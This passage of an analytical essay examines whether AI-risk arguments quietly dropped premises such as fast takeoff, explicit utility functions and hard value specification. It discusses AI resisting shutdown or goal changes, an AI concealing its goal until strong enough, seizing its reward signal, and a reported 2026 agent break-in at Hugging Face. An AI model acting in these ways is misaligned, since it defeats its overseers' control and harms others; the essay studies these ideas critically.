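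His output test for a slow takeoff may also fail. If world output first doubles within a single year in 2032, the takeoff counts as slow only if output also doubled over a four-year period that ended before 2032, and so began no later than January 2028. The sooner AI transforms the economy, the less time there is for a slow takeoff by this definition. If the four-year doubling never comes, gradualists will be tempted to say that output was only ever a rough indicator and that the technology itself improved smoothly. Some of them already say that output is the wrong thing to measure. In 2021 Yudkowsky complained about a similar argument, in which people look back after any sudden event and find an earlier system that makes it seem continuous.

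### Verdicts

Bostrom used speed as a premise in 2014. His argument that one project could gain a decisive advantage depends on it, and when he told readers which claim was not part of his argument, he didn't name speed. He also discussed worlds in which no single project gets ahead, so he didn't think a slow takeoff would remove the danger. None of the critics here quotes him as saying that speed was never essential, and the accusation of saying so after the evidence came in does not apply to him.

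Yudkowsky listed the intelligence explosion first among his theses in 2013 and drew conclusions that needed it, so he would be wrong to say today that it had never been a premise. In the supplement, he and Soares say that their arguments do not require it, which is accurate of their current arguments. He had written down the main replacements for that premise by June 2022, several months before ChatGPT. In 2021 he also warned Christiano against treating one scenario of self-improvement as the "lynchpin" of his worldview, though he was distancing himself from that scenario and not from the expectation of a jump. He repaired the argument before most of the evidence that critics cite appeared. Whether the repair is good enough depends on how little people can learn from weaker systems.

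Soares can fairly say that his belief that AI is important did not depend on an intelligence explosion, because the core claims he published in 2015 did not include one. But those claims do not show that his near-certainty in 2025 never depended on a fast takeoff.

Harms and Bensinger are right that the 2025 book does not assume fast progress. Bensinger's further claim, that slower progress would hardly improve our chances, is much harder to defend.

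Garfinkel was right that fast takeoff was a premise in the classic texts, and he said that the concern might survive without it. Collier was right that the older argument depended on fast takeoff, but wrong to read that argument into the new book. MacAskill's objection doesn't depend on this history, because he disputes the replacement premise directly. Evidence about who is right will come as weaker systems do more and more of the work.

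## Explicit utility functions: three meanings and which of them language models contradict

The claim that "AI will have a utility function" is harder to judge than fast takeoff, which both sides agree is about speed. The phrase has several meanings, and the evidence from language models affects each one differently. A critic can point out that nobody wrote a utility function into ChatGPT, and a defender can answer that the claim doesn't require anyone to have written one.

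### One phrase, three claims

Someone who says that an AI system has a utility function may mean any of these:

- The system stores the function. It contains the function and consults it when it chooses. A function of this kind is explicit.
- A function fits the system's choices. An observer can describe them as maximising some function, whether or not the system contains one.
- The system pursues goals. It steers towards certain states of the world, and keeps doing so when circumstances change.

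A system can meet one of these descriptions without meeting the others. A chess program may store a rule that scores positions and still make no attempt to stay switched on. To find out whether a system pursues goals, a researcher can vary its starting conditions and see whether it reaches the same outcome. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, an older paper from the Future of Humanity Institute, gives the example of an agent that ends up making ice cream in any circumstances and so presumably has ice cream among its goals.

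Language models contradict the claim about storage, at least as a forecast of how people would build AI. Developers adjust the numbers in a neural network until it predicts text well, then adjust them again so that it earns more reward. The training program uses a formula, called a loss function, to score the network's errors and change the network, but the finished model does not calculate this formula when it answers a question. Nobody ever writes down how much the model should value, say, a cured patient.

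The other two claims are about behaviour, so we can't settle them just by looking at how developers built the system.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about choices between lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities, such as a 70% chance of one thing and a 30% chance of another. Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) sets out the four conditions that the theorem places on an agent's preferences.

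1. Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
3. Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, when the rest of the lottery is the same.
4. Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture is worse.

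An agent meets all four conditions exactly when there is a function *u* such that it always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value of *u*. The function is unique except for its scale and zero point, which can differ as they do between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C. We set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. To find u(B), we offer the agent a choice between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability *p* and C otherwise, and raise *p* until the agent is indifferent. If that happens at 0.7, then u(B) = 0.7. The agent will choose B over a coin flip between A and C, because 0.7 is more than 0.5. If we multiply all the utilities by 10 and add 5, they become 15, 12 and 5. The coin flip now has an expected utility of 10, so the agent still chooses B. If we square the original utilities instead, we get 1, 0.49 and 0. The order is the same, but the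 coin flip now has a higher expected utility than B, so the squared function doesn't describe this agent's preferences.

The theorem does not imply that any particular agent meets the conditions, or that an agent that meets them stores *u* anywhere. To use the theorem to make forecasts about AI, people needed a reason to think AI systems would come to meet the conditions.

### Three dollars a lap

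The usual reason is the money pump, like the penny swaps of apples, pears and plums. Omohundro gave a version with cities in a March 2008 talk and posted the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). An agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Suppose it has a ticket to New York and $100, and will pay $1 for any swap it prefers.

| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Money left |
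|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New York and $1 | Memphis | $99 |
| 2 | Memphis and $1 | Chicago | $98 |
| 3 | Chicago and $1 | New York | $97 |

The agent has its original ticket back and is $3 poorer. After 33 rounds it has $1 left. No utility function over the three cities fits these choices, since it would have to give Memphis a higher number than New York, New York a higher number than Chicago, and Chicago a higher number than Memphis.

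Omohundro thought economic competition and natural selection remove such weaknesses, but only the ones that a competitor is currently exploiting. A self-improving AI would look for all its possible weaknesses and fix them in advance, if this did not take too many resources. He concluded that in the limit it would behave like the rational agent of economic theory.

The pump punishes preferences that run in a circle. That covers only part of transitivity and none of the other three conditions.

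### One point for whatever happened

In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, argued that even an agent which meets all the conditions need not pursue goals. His example is a robot that only twitches left or right, which has eight possible histories over three moments. If it twitches left, right, left, then it perfectly maximises a utility function that gives 1 to that history and 0 to the other seven. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point about any agent, since the agent could rate its actual history above every other. Where chance plays a part, Shah's version gives the agent a point for each action it was going to take anyway, given what had happened so far.

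The construction even works for the traveller. If the history in which it buys three tickets and ends up in New York with $97 has utility 1, the traveller has lost nothing by its own utility function. So if an "outcome" can be a whole history, the claim that some utility function fits an AI's choices rules out no behaviour. The claim does rule out some behaviour if outcomes are states of the world, such as holding a New York ticket and $97. But then, Shah argued, we need a separate reason to think that the AI cares about states of the world.

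He also thought that anyone who rests the risk argument on the theorem alone should find the argument odd. In a world without chance, the theorem requires little more than transitive preferences, and it would be strange to derive human extinction from them.

Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, called Shah's argument technically sound but thought it missed an important connection between coherence and goals. Another reader doubted that Yudkowsky had ever made the claim Shah was attacking, and took Yudkowsky to mean only that if an agent pursues goals, expected utility is the right way to model it. Shah answered that readers came away with the stronger claim whether or not Yudkowsky had made it. That justifies correcting the readers, but it isn't evidence that Yudkowsky held the claim and later dropped it.

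Shah was not arguing that AI is safe, since he expected people to have other reasons for building systems that pursue goals. He later said that the promise of deep reinforcement learning had made him think such systems more likely. He also thought that a system with a stored utility function would usually pursue goals, because a function simple enough to write down would probably be about something recognisable. A defender of the risk argument who expected people to write the function in therefore had a reason to expect goals. That reason does not apply to language models, which have no written-in utility function.

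Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defended the weaker position that coherence arguments show a pressure towards goals but don't guarantee them. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she listed difficulties with this position and described an entity that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a problem with how it values oranges and lowers their value to match pears. It now prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples, so its preferences are still circular. She thought such failed repairs were probably rarer than successful ones, but didn't know.

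Grace also pointed out that exact utility maximisation requires too much computation for any physical system, so real systems can only approximate it. A house-tidying robot made of thousands of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north", might do its job well and never come under pressure to become more coherent.

### An egg, an album and a dollar

Thornley challenged the link between money pumps and the theorem. AI safety writers had often claimed that there are coherence theorems, which show that any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, meaning one that leaves it worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none. He found that none of the theorems they cited establishes this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not mention losses. Dutch book arguments, which are about bets that guarantee a loss,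 constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

Thornley argued that completeness is the weak spot. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg, but it may still have no preference. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, which completeness rules out.

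A trader can try to exploit this gap in the agent's preferences. The agent starts with the egg and a dollar, swaps them for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg alone. It had no preference against either swap, but it has lost a dollar. It can avoid this loss by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and dollar, it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. This rule never requires it to act against its preferences, because it did not prefer the egg to the album. So an agent can have incomplete preferences, which no utility function represents, and still be safe from this kind of trader.

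Shah replied with a short proof that an agent nobody can money-pump has no circular preferences, and offered it as a coherence theorem. Thornley accepted the proof but noted that it rules out only circular preferences. They ended up agreeing on the mathematics but disagreeing about whether it is a serious mistake to leave out an assumption when stating a theorem in plain English. Another participant in the discussion of *There are no coherence theorems* thought completeness was a reasonable condition and challenged Thornley to build a concrete case against it.

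That challenge is fair, because an agent with gaps in its preferences might be possible in theory and useless in practice. But it means that whether AI systems have complete preferences depends on what training produces, which a theorem can't determine.

### What the older authors wrote

Omohundro is the best test case, since Thornley traces the claim about exploitable agents back to a 2007 paper of his. In the abstract of *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro wrote that systems which improve themselves will be under pressure to clarify their goals and "represent them as economic utility functions". He was predicting an explicit utility function, not assuming one. The section on rationality in the published version, Omohundro (2008), starts by assuming that the systems will try to improve themselves.

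He was clearer still in the March 2008 talk, where he said he did not care whether a system was built from neural nets, theorem provers or anything else, because all would face the same pressures. People might at first encode a system's goals implicitly, "buried" in an algorithm. The system would then realise that its future versions would modify themselves, and would make its goals explicit so that those changes served its goals.

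Omohundro did assume goals, since he defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by acting in the world. His example of a chess robot that resists being turned off still works under the deletion test when we remove the stored utility function. The robot needs a goal and enough foresight to see that it can't play chess once it is off. But for his claim that a system will guard its utility function against changes, he argued that the function had to be explicit, and he discussed exceptions that arise because it takes up physical storage.

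He was also inconsistent about the starting point. He wrote elsewhere that people would initially supply a chess system's goal in a formal language such as predicate logic, but by *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), his chess robot starts with a utility function that rewards winning games.

MIRI made the assumption openly. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, its paper from about 2012, considers a future design "realized by a utility function that encodes value for states of affairs", not "today's reinforcement learning agents". It sets reinforcement learners aside because such an agent might seize control of its own reward signal. Omohundro's example is a chess robot told to maximise the number in its win counter, which it can raise without playing. Daniel Dewey, whose 2011 work on learning values the MIRI paper cites, had argued that the problem disappears if the system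 judges each proposed change to itself by the values it has before the change.

Early work on value learning, the problem of getting a machine to acquire the right values, thus modelled the machine as having a utility function and asked what the function should contain. Nate Soares and colleagues used the example of a shutdown button to show how difficult this could be. If the function gives shutdown too low a value, the system resists. If the value is too high, the system provokes people into pressing the button. If the system is indifferent, it takes large risks and forces a shutdown in all but the best outcomes. These results depend on the system acting as a maximiser, though not on how it stores the function. They don't automatically apply to a system whose behaviour only roughly fits a utility function.

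Bostrom falls somewhere in between. According to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, he examined superintelligent systems as rational utility-maximisers, and one of his examples depends on that assumption. A machine told to make a million paperclips and then stop can never be completely certain of its count, so it turns the planet into counting equipment. To a maximiser that values nothing else, even a gain from 99.9% to 99.99% certainty justifies any sacrifice. A machine that stopped once it was fairly sure would leave the planet alone. But his instrumental convergence thesis is about agents with "any of a wide range of final goals", and does not mention utility functions.

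In his 2016 talk on alignment, Yudkowsky used the claim about fit. He said that if you avoid certain self-defeating behaviours, you "will be behaving as if you have a utility function". The words "as if" leave open whether the function is stored. In 2021, in a discussion that Thornley quotes, he complained about people who propose escaping the danger by building a good optimiser that "doesn't use these explicit expected utilities". He thought that whatever made the system good at optimising would have the same structure anyway.

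Soares's four claims of 2015, which left out the intelligence explosion, do not mention utility functions either.

### Doubts before the chatbots

In a 2020 forum discussion of how arguments for AI risk had changed, one participant recalled that people had commonly assumed advanced AI would maximise a utility function. Nobody knew how such AI would work, but this description seemed to hold for any design. Over the previous few years, the participant wrote, many people on the forum had come to reject this argument or find it vacuous or underspecified. The participant did not say whether they were right.

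Another participant asked for names and did not remember anyone denying that utility functions are a useful abstraction. The reply cited Shah's objection and Drexler's argument against modelling future AI as having a single long-term utility function. The shift is only one observer's impression, and the participant who asked for names had not noticed it.

Most of the doubt that the participant described began before language models were widely used, and did not depend on them. Shah published his objection in 2018 and Drexler published his in 2019. OpenAI released its first GPT model in 2018, GPT-3 in 2020, and ChatGPT in November 2022. Shah's reasons were mathematical and would have been just as good in 2008. However, neural networks had been taking over AI research since 2012, and they may well have made people more willing to listen to such objections.

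### Five hundred outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether a utility function fits the choices of language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed pairs of descriptions to 18 open and 5 proprietary models, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They estimated the probability of each choice by repeating questions and swapping the order of the options.

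They then gave every outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and modelled the choices as

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x is ahead of y by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. If no set of averages and variances predicts the answers well, the preferences are incoherent.

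The fit was better for larger models, which also had fewer circular preferences. Random answers would make 25% of triples circular, since two of the eight ways to settle three pairs are circular, but the rate for the largest models was below 1%. Larger models' preferences between lotteries also came closer to the expected utility of the outcomes. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

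Unlike Shah's construction, this test could have failed, because Mazeika and colleagues fixed the outcomes beforehand and checked their fitted functions against the models' choices. For smaller models it partly did fail. The result fits Omohundro's and Yudkowsky's expectation that more capable systems would be more coherent. But Omohundro expected systems to become coherent by redesigning themselves, whereas these models became coherent through training on more data. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that larger models' preferences resemble one another because their training data overlaps. If so, the models may have picked up much of their consistency from people's writing.

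The experiment has limits that matter for the dispute with Thornley. Mazeika and colleagues took decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but the models had to answer "A" or "B" and had no way to express a lack of preference. A split between the two answers could therefore mean either indifference or a preferential gap. To tell which, they would have to improve one option slightly and see whether the answers shift, as with the dollar and the egg. The choices are also only answers to questions, with no consequences for the model. Finally, the utility function's 60% score on open-ended questions leaves many choices unexplained.

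Their most striking figures need extra caution. They report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They derived this rate by fitting a curve, U = a ln N + b, to the utility of saving N lives in each country. They did not ask the model for it directly, and they note that the model may deny any such preference. If *a* is 1, a gap of 2.3 between the two countries' values of *b* gives an exchange rate of 10, and a gap of 3.0 gives 20. Modest errors in the fitted utilities can therefore double the rate.

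The team also looked for a stored function by training simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read an outcome's utility from the network's internal activity. In larger models the probes did almost as well as the functions fitted directly to the choices. This gives some support even to the claim that models store a utility function, if "stored" can mean something that training put there. But a probe shows only that the information is present. The model might use it to choose or might compute it as a by-product. To find out which, an experimenter would have to change the activity and see whether the choices change.

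The results are mixed on the drives that Omohundro predicted. Larger models were more opposed to having their values changed, though Mazeika and colleagues stress that this does not show that the models resist changes in practice. Larger models were also more averse to gaining power by force, and their liking for other kinds of power did not change with scale.

In 2026 the debate moved to training. After OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face that July, a defender of coherence arguments returned to Shah's objection. The defender wrote that reinforcement learning grades later outcomes, so it penalises strategies that go round in circles and would "crush out" a preference for histories full of pointless trades. Agents with such preferences, the defender argued, would have been too incoherent to carry out the attack. A critic answered that this is a good argument but an addition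 to the old one. To conclude that an AI is dangerous, the critic said, we need to know both that it cares about outcomes and what follows if it does, and the defender's past writings had tended to assume the first without arguing for it.

### Who gave up which claim

Around 2012, MIRI's researchers assumed that an AI would have a stored utility function. By 2016, Yudkowsky was making the weaker claim that a utility function would fit the AI's behavior. This was two years before the first GPT model, so evidence from language models can't have prompted the change. Critics can fairly complain that neither text mentions the change, and it would be wrong to defend MIRI by saying that nobody there had ever assumed an explicit function.

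Omohundro's argument did not start from an explicit utility function, as he said in a 2008 talk. But explicitness played a part in it, since he predicted that self-improving systems would write their goals down. Language models have not refuted this prediction, because they don't yet decide for themselves how to redesign their goals.

None of the defenders discussed here has given up the claim that a utility function will fit advanced systems. Shah showed in 2018 that this claim is empty unless someone specifies what counts as an outcome, and *Utility Engineering* gives some support to a version that specifies outcomes. A defender who moves from "AI will store a utility function" to "some function fits whatever AI does" reduces the claim's content by reinterpreting its words, as Lakatos accused the Cartesians of doing.

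The risk argument still needs the claim about goals, and without the coherence argument it rests on forecasts like Carlsmith's. In 2022 Grace described what people might see if those forecasts were wrong. Companies would have no trouble building systems without goals, most demand would be for systems like GPT that just transform inputs, and nobody would see an incoherent AI making itself more coherent. She wrote this before ChatGPT, so both sides can compare it with what happens next.

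## A dispute over old texts: did anyone claim that AI would not understand human values?

Anyone who wanted to give an AI a utility function had to decide what to put in it. For years MIRI's writers said this would be hard, because people value many things and can't list them all. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, which gave sensible answers to ethical questions and usually did what its users meant. That October Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argued that MIRI had been partly wrong. Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger replied that he had misread them. Both sides relied on old passages, so the dispute is a useful test of what such texts can show.

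Much of the confusion came from three claims that sound alike.

- **Ignorance:** AI will not know what people value.
- **Specification:** people cannot write their values down in a form that a machine could use as its goal.
- **Motivation:** people cannot make an AI act on those values, even if it knows them.

A con artist may know exactly what his victim cares about, so motivation can fail without any ignorance.

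### What Barnett argued

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Barnett says he is not accusing MIRI of claiming that AI would not understand human values. He argues that MIRI thought it was hard both to specify a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does and to get an AI to care about maximising it. He rejects the view that MIRI only ever considered the second task hard.

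He distinguishes such a function from mere understanding. An AI that understands our values might lie about them or stay silent, but the function returns a value for any outcome we ask about.

Barnett cites several texts. In his 2016 talk, Yudkowsky used a fable about programmers who give an AI the wrong utility function to explain why alignment is hard. Soares wrote in a 2016 paper that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things he cared about. On Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas, an author whom Barnett takes to be Yudkowsky called for a function that takes a physical description of the universe and returns what we truly value.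 The author wrote that as of 2017 every formal proposal for obtaining one had failed immediately.

GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones fairly reliably, at least in text. Barnett expected people would soon be able to ask a successor about any outcome and use its answers as the function. He did not claim GPT-4 cares about human values, and he left open how hard it is to make an AI care.

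### What the three replied

Yudkowsky answered that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He said the complexity of human values matters because they have to get into the AI's preferences, not just its predictions. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which would help but don't address the main problem. He wrote that MIRI was "always in every instance" talking about preferences.

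Barnett protested that he had never accused MIRI of claiming that AI would not understand human values, and he could quote his own post to show it. Yudkowsky's denial that MIRI had made this claim was therefore accurate but did not answer Barnett's argument. Yudkowsky's point about preferences was more relevant. If MIRI's writers always used "specification" to mean putting the right content into an AI's goals, a separate program that gives good verdicts on request does not do that.

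Soares at first made the same mistake about Barnett's thesis. After Barnett clarified it, Soares said the hard part was to single out concepts that stay good when a powerful system optimises for them. Knowing that you should call an ambulance when a friend is in labour and your car has a flat tyre, he argued, doesn't show that ability. Barnett asked him to name something that people can do but models won't be able to do by, say, 2028.

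Soares predicted that if one of the upcoming models were trained only on data up to 1990 and asked what superintelligent machines should do, it would not come up with the idea of giving them the goal of doing whatever people would want on reflection. He warned that this prediction only touched on the ability he meant. He also said that choosing a goal was less than a fifth of the whole problem, and not very hard if the goal can be specified indirectly in this way.

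Bensinger went through the cited passages. The AI in the 2016 fable talks with its programmers in English and works out that they would disapprove of its plans, so Yudkowsky was not describing a machine that fails to understand people. Bensinger said that Soares used "safely extracting" preferences to mean finding the part of an AI that models human preferences and connecting it to the AI's goals. But he conceded that MIRI's use of the term "value specification" had probably been needlessly confusing.

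### The burning building, 2007

Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which resets time until a chosen outcome occurs. Suppose your mother is trapped in a burning building. The device has no mind and does not accept English, so you show it her photograph and set it to favour futures in which she is farther from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If you forbid explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

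This is a clear statement of the specification claim. The ignorance claim doesn't come up, because the Pump has no mind that could know anything. The motivation claim doesn't come up either, because the Pump reliably pursues whatever function its owner enters. Yudkowsky says that the only safe genie is one that shares all your criteria of judgement, but he doesn't discuss how hard it would be to build one, so the essay only weakly supports the view that motivation was always the difficult part.

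*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* now opens with a note signed "EY, May 2024", seven months after Barnett's post and more than sixteen years after the essay was published. Another online copy does not open with the note. Yudkowsky says in the note that people are misrepresenting the essay as proof that he or MIRI thought superintelligences would struggle to understand human values. He adds that the example is not literally about an AI, and that the point concerns the complexity of what an AI would have to want.

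He is right that the essay does not contain the ignorance claim, which is clear even without the note. He is also right that the Pump is not an AI, although the essay starts by classifying genies, some of them intelligent, and warns that cleverer genies will find plans we would never think of. But even with the note, the essay still makes the specification claim. Barnett never made the accusation that the note answers, so citing it does not rebut him.

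### The genie that knows, 2013 and 2014

Bensinger's "The genie knows, but doesn't care" (September 2013) is closer to Yudkowsky's later account. Bensinger argues that a superintelligence would keep the flawed goals its programmers gave it, long after it became smart enough to understand their values fully. So ten years before the dispute, he had already rejected the claim that a superintelligence would not understand human values.

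He then asks why programmers couldn't instruct the early "seed" version of the AI to adopt friendly values once it can work out what they are. He answers that somebody has to code the instruction, and the seed has no representation of what the programmers mean by "friendliness". So he does assume that the seed doesn't understand human values when people set its goals. "We never said that AI wouldn't understand our values" is therefore true only of the superintelligence in this essay, not of the seed.

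Part of Bensinger's argument fails without the assumption that the seed AI does not understand human values. If the system already had the relevant concept, programmers could refer to it, and their remaining problem would be making the system pursue it. Bensinger told Barnett that some points in the essay were wrong or confusingly written, including the suggestion that anyone could hand an AI a finished utility function. He also said that he wrote it before he worked at MIRI. Another defender had cited the essay as written by someone then at MIRI, so readers who relied on that citation would have attributed it to the institute.

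Bostrom made a similar pair of claims in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagines an AI that is told to make people happy and does so by putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. He considers the objection that a superintelligence would surely know we didn't mean this, and replies that it may well know. But its goal is happiness as the programmers coded it, so its only reason to do what they meant would be to hide that goal until it is strong enough to act on it. He later warns that programmers cannot wait to solve the problem until the AI easily understands their intentions, because by then it would resist changes to its goals.

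| Text | AI won't know our values | We can't write them down | We can't make AI act on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2007 | Does not arise | Claimed | Does not arise |
| Bensinger, 2013 | Claimed for the early AI, denied for superintelligence | Claimed | Claimed |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Assumed until the AI can resist, denied for superintelligence | Claimed | Claimed |
| Yudkowsky's talk, 2016 | Denied in the fable | Claimed | Claimed |
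| Soares's paper, 2016 | Denied for an intelligent enough machine | Claimed | Claimed |

In the table, "claimed" means that the author thought the task very hard, since none of them thought it impossible. The specification claim also needs qualifying, because MIRI's technical agenda, which Barnett quotes in a footnote, calls it implausible that anyone could write out human intentions by hand but proposes that machines could learn them from data, as they learn to recognise cats. Language models are consistent with both statements. They are evidence against the narrower expectation that even a learned version would be very hard to get before AI became dangerous.

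### When the understanding arrives

In the discussion under *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, a commenter called Gallabytes told Yudkowsky that everyone agrees he expected a superintelligence to understand whatever humans understand. Gallabytes said the dispute is about the systems that come before it.

Some evidence suggests that Yudkowsky expected understanding to come late. In 2010 he replied "Well said" to a remark that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. Bensinger later acknowledged that neither he nor Yudkowsky predicted such good language ability so early. But he objected that misjudging when machines would master language is different from having thought that this mastery would solve much of the alignment problem. The objection is fair to Yudkowsky's remark, which is a forecast without an argument.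 It works less well for Bensinger's own 2013 essay and for Bostrom's book, where people can't simply use an AI's understanding because it arrives late.

The 2016 fable points the other way, since its AI understands its programmers while they can still edit its goals, but Yudkowsky may have let it speak English just to make the story easier to tell.

One later reviewer of Barnett's post recalled the old view as being that a superintelligence could extract human values, but its knowledge would be no use to us because it would kill us. By 2023 a language model had extracted approximate values without killing anyone. Using "we", the reviewer described this as a general change of mind that people should admit to. This recollection also dates from long afterwards, but it agrees with what Bensinger and Bostrom wrote at the time.

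### Whether early understanding helps

Barnett endorsed another reader's summary of the disagreement, in which Yudkowsky thinks human values are a small target that training is unlikely to hit by chance, and Barnett replies that a very short instruction to ask GPT what is good can now pick out the target. A defender of MIRI answered that an instruction to "dial a random phone number" and ask whoever picks up is also short, and nobody thinks it solves part of alignment. Gallabytes thought this was a bad comparison because a stranger on the phone is slower than the AI and lacks the context of its decision, while a language model inside the system could share its knowledge and follow its reasoning.

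Another commenter granted that more knowledge makes our values easier to point to, but noted that it makes every other goal easier to point to as well. Suppose, for illustration, that a well-informed system needs 30 bits to pick out "what people value" from everything it knows, and 20 bits to pick out "what people will approve of". If training favours simpler goals by a factor of two per bit, the system is

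$$2^{30-20} = 1024$$

times as likely to end up with the second goal. Shortening both descriptions by the same amount leaves the ratio where it was. Nobody has measured these lengths in a real system, and the order could turn out to be the reverse.

The researcher John Wentworth argued that good answers are weak evidence about motivation. He imagined a program that predicts human text by simulating physics in the smallest detail. It would answer moral questions as people do, but nothing in it would correspond to the concept of human values, so a programmer would have nothing to connect to its goals. GPT-4 is not built like this, and Wentworth allowed that research on the internals of models could provide relevant evidence. His example does show that the specification and motivation claims need not both be true, which Barnett had accepted from the start.

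### Notes, edits and memories

Yudkowsky's note of May 2024 is good evidence of what he believed when he wrote it, but it is only testimony about what he believed in 2007, written by a party to a dispute that had already begun. That doesn't make it false, and the texts from 2013 to 2016 independently support its main point about superintelligence.

Barnett has also edited his post, and told Bensinger that he had added a clarification. Bensinger's reply quotes an earlier version of one sentence, in which Barnett wrote that GPT-4 is good at distinguishing valuable outcomes from worthless ones. The sentence now also includes the claim that GPT-4 "literally executes your intended instructions in practice". Barnett makes nearly the same claim elsewhere in the post, in a line that another commenter quoted, so the edit does not add a new argument. But someone who compares today's post with the 2023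 replies may think that the commenters ignored wording they never saw.

A year later Barnett restated his point and said that the new version was not identical to the old one. It addressed a common belief on the forum LessWrong around 2015, that a general AI would follow its assigned goal to a literal and disastrous extreme. He argued that this belief does not describe language models, because they generally do what users mean. This claim is about how AI behaves, so it brings in the question of motivation, which his original post had set aside.

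Vojta Kovařík, who agreed with MIRI that the problem was never about predicting preferences, had already given an answer that fits the new version. He wrote that current models do care about our preferences, but that "it was never about" getting some AI to care. It was about getting powerful AIs to care robustly enough that they still care when they optimise much harder. The 2016 fable supports him, because its AI behaves well until it becomes smarter. He also said he would change his mind if users could not trick models into misbehaving, even without extra filters on the models' inputs or outputs.

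The defenders relied on memory too. Yudkowsky wished somebody had archived his old conversations so he could search them for the distinction between prediction and preference. Soares recalled Yudkowsky making similar points but had not looked them up. One reviewer of the post thought that someone who read the essays in 2024 would know what they said better than someone who read them in 2008, and this applies to their author too.

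## How to check when a premise was declared inessential

The table compares the five cases covered so far.

| Case | Claim that people dropped or weakened | Before or after the contrary evidence | What replaced it | New testable content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prout's hypothesis | Every element's measured weight is a whole number | After, by about a century | Isotopes, each with a nearly whole-number weight | Yes: lead from different ores should differ in weight, and it did |
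| Realism | States typically balance against the strongest power | Gilpin before, most others after | Rival claims about threat, leaders' beliefs and profit | Some, spread over theories that contradict one another |
| Fast takeoff | AI will improve too quickly for people to correct mistakes | Yudkowsky's replacement before most of it, Harms's remark after | One critical try, with few lessons carried over from weaker systems | Little so far |
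| Explicit utility function | Advanced AI will store a utility function | Before, in Yudkowsky's case | A function that fits the system's choices | Only if someone fixes the outcomes beforehand |
| Specifying human values | Even a learned account of our values will come too late to use | After, though defenders deny dropping anything | AI must still act on our values when it optimises much harder | A few predictions, such as Soares's about a model trained on data up to 1990 |

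The timing of a revision does not show whether it is a good one. Chemists revised Prout's claim very late, yet theirs is the only replacement that led to a surprising prediction confirmed by measurement. Yudkowsky weakened the utility function claim before there were any GPT models, but the version he kept is hard to test.

The contrary evidence is also much firmer in some rows than in others. By 1860 even Marignac accepted the measurements of chlorine as exact, and the Elmans conceded that Schroeder's history was a problem for Waltz. On takeoff, both sides expected smooth progress at this stage. On human values, the two sides mostly agree about what GPT-4 can do but disagree about whether anyone had denied that AI would be able to do it.

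In the last four rows, people have disputed who said what and when. A careful search could settle much of that.

### Seven steps

1. Write down the claim, and the conclusion it is supposed to support.
2. Name the person who is supposed to have held it.
3. Date the evidence against the claim.
4. Collect everything that person published on the subject before and after that date, without selecting.
5. Have two readers code each text separately as "listed as a premise", "used in an inference", "called dispensable" or "silent".
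6. Report how often the readers agreed.
7. Compare the codes before the date with the codes after it.

The conclusion matters in step 1 because an author can need a claim for one conclusion but not for another, as Yudkowsky did with the intelligence explosion in 2013. Readers should therefore code each text separately for each conclusion, and the codes may differ.

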